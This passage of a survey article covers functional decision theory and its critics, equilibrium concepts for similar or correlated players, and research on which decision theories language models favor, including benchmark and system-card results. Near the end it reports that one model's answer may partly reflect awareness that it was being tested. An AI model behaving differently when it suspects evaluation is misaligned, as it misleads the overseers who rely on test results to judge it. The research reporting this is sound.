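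Wherever Death is, going to either city is better than climbing Olympus, since even dying in a city ($0) beats surviving on the mountain (−$1). A CDT agent follows this dominance reasoning, so she never climbs and dies in a city with nothing. FDT and EDT agents climb Olympus, meet Death there and get $500.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from a blackmailer who predicts payment | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
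| Message that is good news only to those who pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | No stable answer | Stay |
| Death on Olympus | Climb | Go to a city | Climb |

Levinstein and Soares chose these cases because they expected more agreement about them than about Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, doubted that such agreement exists. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in the random-coin case, and that he knew of no case in which a properly stated CDT went wrong.

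### Acts that are worse for the person choosing

Schwarz's main objection concerns the first kind of blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thought it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz answered that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since this person has already received a threat.

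He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for refusing on the grounds that agents who refuse lose less on average. Schwarz replied that this depends on which agents one compares. Those who refuse do better if the average includes everyone the blackmailer considered threatening, but among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better.

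A reader objected that a reliable blackmailer rarely threatens an FDT agent, so the cases in which the agent does worse are rare. Schwarz agreed about the averages but thought a better test was how well a theory's users do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this test was better either.

Another of his cases involves no blackmailer or predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position would have no children and would be happier.

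One reader replied that the case is incoherent if every ancestor reasoned this way, because someone must have started the line. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only a probable connection between father and son. The case is awkward for FDT because the son already exists and nobody rewards him for his choice. But an FDT agent evaluates the function that he and his father share, and a family whose members all declined would have ended before him. Whether he should count his existence as a benefit is the same question as in the blackmail case.

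Schwarz proposed that changing what agents care about could also make them resist threats and cooperate with their twins. A CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent. This explains how evolution could have produced such behavior without FDT, but it doesn't answer the original question of what an agent facing her twin should do if she cares only about herself.

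### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill pressed the same objection with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

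CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left. If her function responds to the bomb by taking Left, the predictor almost certainly leaves Left empty and she saves $100. If it responds by taking Right, she pays $100 every time. Taking Left is the better policy unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death.

MacAskill thought this violates a basic requirement he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that the agent is like a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor and complains that the bet now looks foolish. Given the probabilities in the problem, taking Left was the better plan. Demski added that anyone posing a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it.

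Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback, because an agent who follows it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and so would have won nothing if the coin had come up heads. But someone who accepts the principle can reply that she should have bound herself to pay beforehand, and that without such a commitment she has no reason to pay.

Another reader pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulated Left box was empty, the agent's response to a visible bomb had no effect on the prediction, so an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would still take Right, because only the real person can burn. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. The reader thought this was a problem in applying UDT to people, though perhaps not in designing an AI.

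Other defenses followed, including *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). The disagreement about Bomb has changed little, because the two sides accept each other's arithmetic but differ over whether an agent should judge her options by the probabilities she had before she saw the bomb or by those she has now.

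### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that no theory wins everywhere, since someone could punish FDT agents for following FDT. They claimed only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, not how she decides. They couldn't define fairness exactly, because a game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would responds only to behavior, yet that agent always loses it.

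MacAskill thought that an advantage within an undefined class of problems was weak support for FDT. He also suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were answering a different question from the one causal theorists ask. CDT is a standard for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares asked which theory one would want a daughter to follow, which is a question about what sort of agent it is good to be, and the answer depends on the world she lives in. A causal theorist can apply CDT to both questions and answer them differently, as Parfit did with the hitchhiker.

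Demski accepted that the paper had been unclear about this, but thought that UDT had a precise standard. If a single agent's situation can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value at the start. This standard gives the claim of better performance an exact meaning in such cases, but it does not show that an agent partway along a branch has a reason to follow the policy, which causal theorists deny.

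### Which function does a machine compute?

FDT also depends on facts about which physical systems compute which functions, and MacAskill argued that there are no such facts. He described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer, so the two compute different functions. But if it means "positive" abroad, they compute the same function in different notation. The physical workings of the calculators do not determine which interpretation is right. So whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

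On either interpretation, someone who knows what one calculator will show can still work out what the other will show. FDT needs only some dependence between their outputs, so the calculators need not compute the same function. MacAskill expected the same difficulty to arise for any account of that dependence, because on most theories of computation a physical process carries out many computations at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, she would have to suppose that her choice altered the economy too.

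Demski agreed that a good theory must rule this out and that nobody had a satisfactory one. But Demski thought facts about computation were needed anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. This would not persuade someone who denies that minds are computations.

MacAskill had a related worry about predictors who don't model the agent at all. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. FDT then seems to recommend taking two boxes, even though one-boxers still get rich. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts this result for a predictor who looks only at eye color. The result is a serious problem for anyone who takes one box because one-boxers end up wealthy, but not for someone who does so because the predictor has reproduced her reasoning. A forecast based on nationality doesn't reproduce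 her reasoning, just as the gene in the chewing-gum case doesn't.

### Logical counterfactuals

FDT lacks a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would be true if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give. This is its largest gap, and Yudkowsky and Soares called it the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. If a function returns "one box" for a given input, supposing that it returns "two boxes" means supposing something mathematically impossible.

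Schwarz had three worries about such suppositions. First, anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million, or a round square. Second, an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities. He therefore doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT meets the conditions of a theorem by Joyce that supports maximizing expected utility. Third, it was unclear what else to hold fixed, such as whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to one.

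Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people can to some extent think about how their choices affect others' predictions of them. Logical inductors have since addressed part of Schwarz's second worry, because they assign useful probabilities to mathematical statements without deriving everything that follows from them. But Demski noted that they had so far produced only something closer to EDT than to FDT, and thought the gap serious enough to seem fatal if any rival theory could avoid it.

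Schwarz suggested avoiding impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is possible. That would work for a predictor who examined her, since the predictor would have examined a different kind of person, but not for a twin in a distant room, who would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but rejected it because she would also have to imagine that everything modeling her actual function had changed to match.

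In some cases FDT's recommendation depends entirely on how someone draws the diagram. The philosopher Andy Egan described a button that kills all psychopaths and that only a psychopath would press. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would decide. On that view, an FDT agent doesn't press the button, because if her function chose to press, she would be a psychopath. But they allow that one could treat psychopathy as a condition that sometimes bypasses a person's reasoning, in which case her decision would have no bearing on whether she has it.

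### Agents who are similar but not identical

The lack of a settled theory of logical counterfactuals does little harm when agents are exact copies. Levinstein and Soares need only the rule that every instance of the same function gives the same output for the same input, which any plausible theory would include. But few real agents are exact copies, and the rule doesn't cover programs that are merely similar.

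Soares and Fallenstein considered an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram is easy to draw if the opponent's program copies the agent's output and sometimes reverses it at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. The diagram is much harder to draw if the opponent has an imperfect model of the agent, or has a separately written program that happens to reason in a similar way.

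The right choice can then differ even when the rate of agreement is the same. Suppose that 60 percent of an agent's possible opponents compute her function and the rest toss a fair coin. If she cooperates, 80 percent of them will match her, and as before she should cooperate. Now suppose that only 20 percent compute her function, while the others cooperate three quarters of the time whatever she does. If she cooperates, 80 percent will again match her, and her expected payoff is still 2.4. But her expected payoff from defecting is 3.4, so she should defect.

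She could distinguish the two groups by defecting, since 80 percent of the first group would match her and only 40 percent of the second. But a deterministic program that cooperates in a given situation always cooperates in it, so its record doesn't show what opponents do when it defects there. It has to compute how much of the agreement would remain if its own output changed. For opponents who share only some of its reasoning, that requires a measure of similarity between algorithms, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no full theory of this exists.

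### Reception

In 2019, MacAskill observed that many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong took FDT very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not, and that few of them had discussed it publicly. The following year, Levinstein and Soares's paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. Publication there shows that FDT had become a position worth arguing about, but isn't evidence that it was widely accepted among philosophers.

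Some later work has compared the theories without trying to settle which is right. In 2020 Noah Topper put FDT agents into competition with followers of other theories in an evolutionary model. Such a contest measures how well a way of choosing spreads, so a causal theorist can accept the results without agreeing that each choice is rational. In 2023 Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli classified CDT, EDT, FDT and their relatives using causal diagrams that represent an agent's decision rule separately from her decision.

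Philosophers now also mention FDT in arguments about other theories. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because two rival theories, FDT and cohesive decision theory, also recommend taking one box. Surveys of philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem can't measure support for FDT, because those who favored one box, 31 percent in 2020, could have been following EDT.

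In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote that virtually all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the rationalist movement complain that the movement makes philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. This claim reflects one critic's impression rather than a survey.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment. A causal theorist could accept much of FDT on that reading. She could agree that committing to refuse blackmail is wise, and still think that someone who never made the commitment should pay if blackmailed.

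## Equilibrium concepts for players who are alike

The dispute over functional decision theory is about what a single agent should do. Game theorists who took up Hofstadter's idea asked which outcomes of a game are stable when the players' choices are linked. The usual test, Nash equilibrium, considers a change in one player's move while holding the other players' moves fixed. Since 2003, several authors have proposed tests in which the other moves may change too.

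### Superrational types

Tohmé and Viglizzo, who defined superrational actions as the best ones for everyone to take together, also asked what players would have to believe to take them. They used types, which in game theory describe everything a player believes about the others' moves and beliefs. A player has a superrational type if she is certain that all the others have the same type and will all take the same superrational action. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player is certain that Column will cooperate.

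That belief alone doesn't give her a reason to cooperate, since she would still get more by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a player with a superrational type does whatever she expects the others to do. A defender of dominance rejects this rule, but with it they prove that if the game has only one superrational action, everyone takes it, so both prisoners cooperate.

Superrational players can also do worse than ordinary ones. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players get nothing, or 0.5 each on average if they toss coins, while the game has Nash equilibria in which both get 1.

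### Dependency equilibria

Row needs beliefs about what Column will do and how his move varies with hers. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already built an equilibrium concept on such beliefs. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he introduced it in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational.

Spohn starts from a joint probability distribution p, which assigns a probability to every pair of moves. Row's conditional expected payoff from a move a is:

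E(a) = Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b)

Here the sum runs over Column's moves b, and u is Row's payoff. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move that a player might make has the highest conditional expected payoff available to her. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these probabilities qualify:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| Row defects | 2/15 | 8/15 |

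If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 3/5, and her expected payoff is 1.8. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/5, and her expected payoff is still 1.8. The same is true for Column, so neither player has a reason to prefer one move to the other.

Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is harder to assess, because the probability of Column's move given that Row defects is undefined if she never defects. Spohn solves this by giving every pair of moves a positive probability, then letting the probabilities of all pairs except mutual cooperation shrink to zero. Suppose both players defect with probability ε, and each defects alone with probability ε². As ε shrinks, Row becomes almost certain that if she defects, Column does too. Her expected payoff therefore approaches 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The same holds for Column, so mutual cooperation is a dependency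 equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If the players' rare lapses into cooperation are unrelated, Row expects to gain almost nothing by cooperating. The theory thus permits cooperation but doesn't require it. Whether mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium also depends on assumptions about moves that nobody makes, a problem similar to that of logical counterfactuals. Mathematicians have proposed other ways of handling such moves, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that one of them excludes some Nash equilibria.

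The main weakness of dependency equilibria is that there are too many of them. A typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, but its dependency equilibria form a continuous, high-dimensional set. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) explains this difference and studies a compromise in which a graph specifies which players' choices may depend on each other.

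Spohn's definition also does not specify where the joint distribution comes from. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues describe agents who predict their own behavior and their surroundings together, so an agent's prediction of what others will do can depend on the action she is considering. They prove that such agents can reproduce any dependency equilibrium if they receive a suitable shared random signal.

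### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed a test in 2010 that uses no probabilities. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone changed their actions in the same proportion. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) states the condition for a list of contributions x as follows, for every player i and every factor a of zero or more:

Uᵢ(x) ≥ Uᵢ(ax)

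Roemer's test, unlike Hofstadter's, doesn't require the players to be in identical positions, because they can contribute different amounts. It suits problems such as overfishing, where each person chooses how much to fish.

The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so the simplest Kantian test is to suppose that everyone makes the same one. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) describes this version, which leads to cooperation, as Hofstadter's reasoning does. Roemer's proportional test applies if the players choose probabilities of cooperating. Cooperating with certainty passes, since both players do worse if both scale their probabilities down. But defecting with certainty also passes, because a probability of zero stays at zero when scaled.

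An example with two neighbors shows how Kantian equilibrium differs from Nash equilibrium. Each chooses how much to contribute to a shared project, receives a benefit equal to the total contribution, and bears a cost equal to half the square of her own contribution. In the Nash equilibrium both contribute 1 and get a net benefit of 1.5, while in the Kantian equilibrium both contribute 2 and get 2, the best they can do together.

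If only one neighbor is a Kantian, the other exploits her. The selfish neighbor still contributes 1, and the Kantian's test leads her to contribute about 1.62. She ends up with 1.31, less than if both had been selfish, while he gets 2.12. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) finds that a Kantian's vulnerability to such players depends on the point from which she measures contributions. Suppose she scales only the part of each contribution above the selfish level of 1. He gives nothing above that level, so scaling changes only her own contribution, and she also gives 1. Two Kantians who use this measure can still give 2 each, but giving 1 each now also passes their test.

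The result can also change when a modeler describes the same actions on a different scale, because a proportional change on one scale may not be proportional on another. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) works out which changes of scale affect the result. Superrationality has a similar problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where the answer depends on how one labels the options.

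Roemer and his critics also disagree about whether self-interested players have a reason to apply the test. A Kantian applies it even when she knows her neighbor will not change his contribution to match hers. Neither evidential decision theory (EDT) nor functional decision theory (FDT) would then give her a reason to contribute more than a selfish person would.

### Perfect prediction

Fourny extended Hofstadter's idea to players who are not alike by assuming that they predict each other perfectly. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, he assumes that the players are rational and foresee the outcome, and that they would still have been rational and foreseen the outcome if one of them had chosen differently. His "perfectly transparent equilibrium" is whatever remains after the players repeatedly eliminate outcomes that conflict with these assumptions.

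1. Each player can be sure of at least 1 by defecting. Neither would knowingly accept 0, so they eliminate both outcomes in which only one player defects.
2. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating leads to 3 and defecting to 1. Neither would knowingly choose defection, so they eliminate mutual defection.
3. Only mutual cooperation remains.

Row might still hope to get 5 by defecting while Column cooperates. Fourny's answer is that Column would have foreseen her defection and would not have cooperated. This is the disputed step of the symmetry argument in a new form, since a causal theorist would hold Column's prediction fixed. But the argument doesn't depend on symmetry, so Fourny can apply it to games like this one:

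| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which pays Row 5 and Column 6. Row can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). With the rest eliminated, Top guarantees Row 6 and Left guarantees Column 8. Only (6, 8) meets both of these new guarantees, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

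A game has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium, and some games have none. When one exists, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Consider a game of chicken in which both drivers get 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the players first eliminate the crash. Going straight then seems to guarantee 3, but no outcome gives 3 to both, so they eliminate all the remaining outcomes. Hofstadter's method, by contrast, recommends swerving. Fourny tested 12 million games with three moves for each player and found an equilibrium in about 9 million. His method does not let players randomize, and it requires each player to rank all outcomes without ties. He extended it in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) to games in which players move at different times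 and may not see each other's moves.

Perfect prediction is a very strong assumption, and weaker ones may leave the prisoner's dilemma unresolved. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass assume players believe that the others would still be rational if someone chose differently, but not that the others would correctly predict that choice. A player can then rule out a move only if its best possible payoff is below another move's worst. The payoff from cooperating can be as high as 3 and the payoff from defecting as low as 1, so neither move is ruled out.

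### Agents with different goals

In "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" (2017), Caspar Oesterheld considered agents who will never meet. A large enough universe probably contains agents who reason much as people do but are too far away to exchange signals with them, and some may have quite different goals. If an evidential reasoner decides to give those agents' goals some weight, her decision is evidence that they will do the same for hers.

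Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned this idea into a game-theoretic model. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource in her region and Bob has 5 in his. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Bob's returns diminish separately in each region, so x units spent on his goal in one region are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.86. Bob gains because the first unit spent on his goal in Alice's region does more for him than the last two units spent in his own.

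For this to work, an agent's choice must be evidence about what agents with other goals will do. If she thinks that everyone who reasons like her also shares her goals, she has nobody to trade with. Suppose there are two goals, with square-root returns to each in each place, and very many agents with equal resources. Each agent thinks that a share q of the others have the other goal. When q is one half, the best symmetric plan is for each to spend half her resources on the other goal, and everyone gains 41 percent. When q is one quarter, each should spend only 10 percent on it, and everyone gains about 5 percent. The gains fall this quickly because each agent expects fewer agents with the other goal to help her, and expects each of them to help less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

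The agents also need to know enough about each other's goals and resources to find a compromise, and they must settle on the same one without negotiating. For example, Bob could spend 1.5 units on Alice's goal instead of 2, and both would still gain. Oesterheld suggests putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximizing the sum. Treutlein objects that some agents might then do worse than if nobody had cooperated. He suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. But it isn't clear what that default is when no bargaining takes place. Some agents may also do better by compromising only among themselves.

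Spohn's concept of dependency equilibrium does not determine which compromise to choose. Treutlein proves that, in his model, any outcome everyone prefers to an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

He also points out a circularity. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent needs to know what her choice implies about the others, but they are trying to work out the same thing about her. She can't finish forming her beliefs before she starts choosing, because how she would respond to the others may affect what they do. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, linked this difficulty to his doubts that the idea has practical implications for people.

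### Observing a degree of similarity

Most of these theories take the link between the players as given. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let players respond to evidence of it. Two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before choosing a move, each policy receives a number indicating how different the two policies are. This gives each policy much less information than the other's source code would.

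In the main example, each policy's owner chooses a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

Suppose Row lowers her threshold to 0.75. The gap is now 0.25, so her policy defects half the time. Column's policy responds to the same gap by defecting a quarter of the time. Row's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75, so she has no reason to make the change. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, though, the same change would raise her average to 3.125. Whether Row gains therefore depends on the payoff for defecting alone as well as on how sharply the other policy reacts.

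Row's threshold affects the input to Column's policy, so a causal decision theorist can accept this reason to cooperate, just as she can with FairBot. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because policies with thresholds of zero or less defect even against exact copies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. They also prove that, under natural conditions on the measure and the game, the best equilibrium for players in identical positions is unique and gives them equal payoffs.

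Players may still fail to find a cooperative equilibrium. When the researchers started with random policies and repeatedly trained each one to respond to the other, the policies usually ended up defecting. The policies reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to exploit random opponents.

### Copying with probability b

A similarity score can also be part of the definition of equilibrium directly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) consider players who start with the same strategy s. A player considering a switch to another strategy s′ assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to s. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no such switch would raise her expected payoff.

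Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose at first that players consider only complete switches from one move to the other.

- From mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperating expects 3b, since she gets 3 if the other copies her and 0 otherwise. Staying put pays 1, so mutual defection is stable only up to b = 1/3.
- From mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defecting expects b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 4b. Staying put pays 3, so mutual cooperation is stable only from b = 1/2.

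Both thresholds are lower than the 5/7 at which an EDT agent starts to cooperate, because an unmatched partner in a similarity equilibrium sticks to the original plan. The 5/7 is based on the assumption that he does the opposite of whatever Row does. If the original plan is defection, he defects whatever Row does, so she can't gain 5 by defecting. If the plan is cooperation, she is sure of 3 if she cooperates.

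Kundu and colleagues' full definition also lets players consider randomizing, which makes both outcomes harder to sustain with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Stable against complete switches | Stable against randomized switches too |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | Up to b = 1/3 | Up to b = 1/4 |
| Mutual cooperation | From b = 1/2 | From b = 2/3 |

To see why, suppose a defector considers cooperating with a small probability ε. If the other player copies her, he randomizes independently, so his overall probability of cooperating is bε. Her own cooperation lowers her expected payoff by about ε, and his raises it by about 4bε, because she will almost always be defecting when he cooperates. The change therefore benefits her when b is above 1/4. A cooperator who considers defecting with probability ε gains about 2ε from her own defections and loses about 3bε from his, so the change benefits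 her when b is below 2/3. When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates in equilibrium with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2. With the paper's own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, all four thresholds equal 1/2.

When b is 0, a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. When b is 1, it is the strategy that is best if everyone uses it, which was Hofstadter's answer. When b is close to 1, each player's payoff is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below the payoff from that best shared strategy, where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With our payoffs, two players and b equal to 0.9, this bound is 0.5, but the actual shortfall is zero because mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 2/3.

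This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of players grows. In the game Hofstadter played with twenty friends, if b is 0.95, the chance that all nineteen others copy a switch is only 38 percent. The guarantee then allows a shortfall of up to $59, more than the $57 each player would get from full cooperation. Cooperation is still stable in that game because each player's winnings are the sum of nineteen separate two-player games, but the general guarantee doesn't show this.

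Kundu and colleagues also prove that, in many games, the ideal outcome is the only equilibrium once b is close enough to 1. Chicken is an exception. If both drivers always swerve, one can gain by going straight very occasionally, because they crash only if both go straight at once. With the paper's payoffs and b = 0.9, each driver goes straight about once in 190 games.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium when b is strictly between 0 and 1. One resembles rock, paper, scissors, except that players who match get 1 each, while a winner gets 2 and a loser gets −2. If both always make the same move, either can switch to the move that beats it and expect 2 − b, which is more than 1. If they randomize, they average less than 1, and at least one of the three moves would give a higher expected score.

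Kundu and colleagues devised the concept to describe reasoning they had observed in language models, and they don't claim that an ideally rational agent would follow it.

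## Language models facing similar agents

Many AI agents now in use run on the same few language models, so near-copies can meet without anyone planning it. For instance, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may be the same model with different instructions. Kundu and colleagues point out that users tend to choose from a handful of the most capable models. Rival companies also train their models on overlapping data, and other researchers have found that these models make similar mistakes and strategic choices. Two such agents are rarely identical, because their instructions and surrounding software usually differ, but they are much more alike than two people are.

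Researchers have studied how language models reason about encounters with similar agents mainly by asking the models what to do in Newcomb-like problems, and by telling them how similar another player is before having them play a game.

### Which theory do models favor?

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, the dataset, now called DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. There are 407 questions that test understanding, for example of what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given story, and these have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box or two.

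Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that understood the theories better also leaned more towards evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic found the same correlation in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, has no section on decision theory. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reported the correlation again. It also reported that models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more when they had more computation to spend on each answer.

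A preference for EDT over CDT doesn't show a belief in EDT, because functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer as EDT to nearly all of these questions. The exceptions include versions of Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. One of the dataset's authors replied there that the results fit a trend towards FDT about as well as a trend towards EDT.

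Excluding questions that also tested something else, Emery Cooper found 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT. One of the 13 resembled the chewing-gum case, and the model chose the equivalent of giving up gum, which FDT rejects. The excluded questions show how hard it is to measure a preference for one decision theory over another. One was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her software will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also answer "no".

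The evidence of FDT reasoning is stronger in Mythos 5. When Anthropic gave it the most computation, it mentioned FDT in most of its written reasoning. In 102 cases it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. One of those 10 was a version of the scandal case, in which paying is good news but does nothing to prevent the scandal, and Mythos 5 refused to pay.

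Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so these counts rely on the model's own interpretation of the theory. They also leave out every case where the model didn't think about FDT. Anthropic added that the refusal to pay might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

### Learned from text or from training

Models may favor these theories because of their training data. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll published on LessWrong, found the major models unanimous on Newcomb's problem. One explanation it offers is that people who write about decision theory online, such as LessWrong's members, tend to hold the views the models expressed. If so, a model that can explain FDT well has probably also been trained on a lot of writing in its favor, and the correlation between understanding and agreement would be weak evidence that better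 reasoning leads to the theory.

Later training can push a model the other way. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, may favor CDT. Suppose a model plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against a copy of itself, and each independently cooperates 60 percent of the time. The model earns 1.8 on average when it cooperates and 3.4 when it defects. Training that rewards the higher-scoring move therefore makes defection more common, until both copies always defect and earn 1 each, instead of the 3 each would earn if both always cooperated.

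*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment of this type with the model Kimi K2.6. After training in environments resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma, the model switched from the EDT answer to the CDT answer on 24 of DTBench's 130 attitude questions, and in the other direction on only 2. Before training, when it opposed CDT, it had mostly sympathized with FDT and updateless decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each said they preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. Models can thus state a view very consistently, but training on games can change such views, as it did with Kimi, even if nobody argues with the model about them.

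### Telling a model how similar its partner is

A model that prefers EDT or FDT should still defect against a stranger whose choice is unlikely to match its own. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas when they are told nothing about the other player. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They defined this as how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They told each model to maximize its own points, and explained that the other player had the same information and was independently trying to maximize its own points.

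The researchers collected ten responses from each model at each percentage. Each response could be a definite move or a probability of cooperating.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
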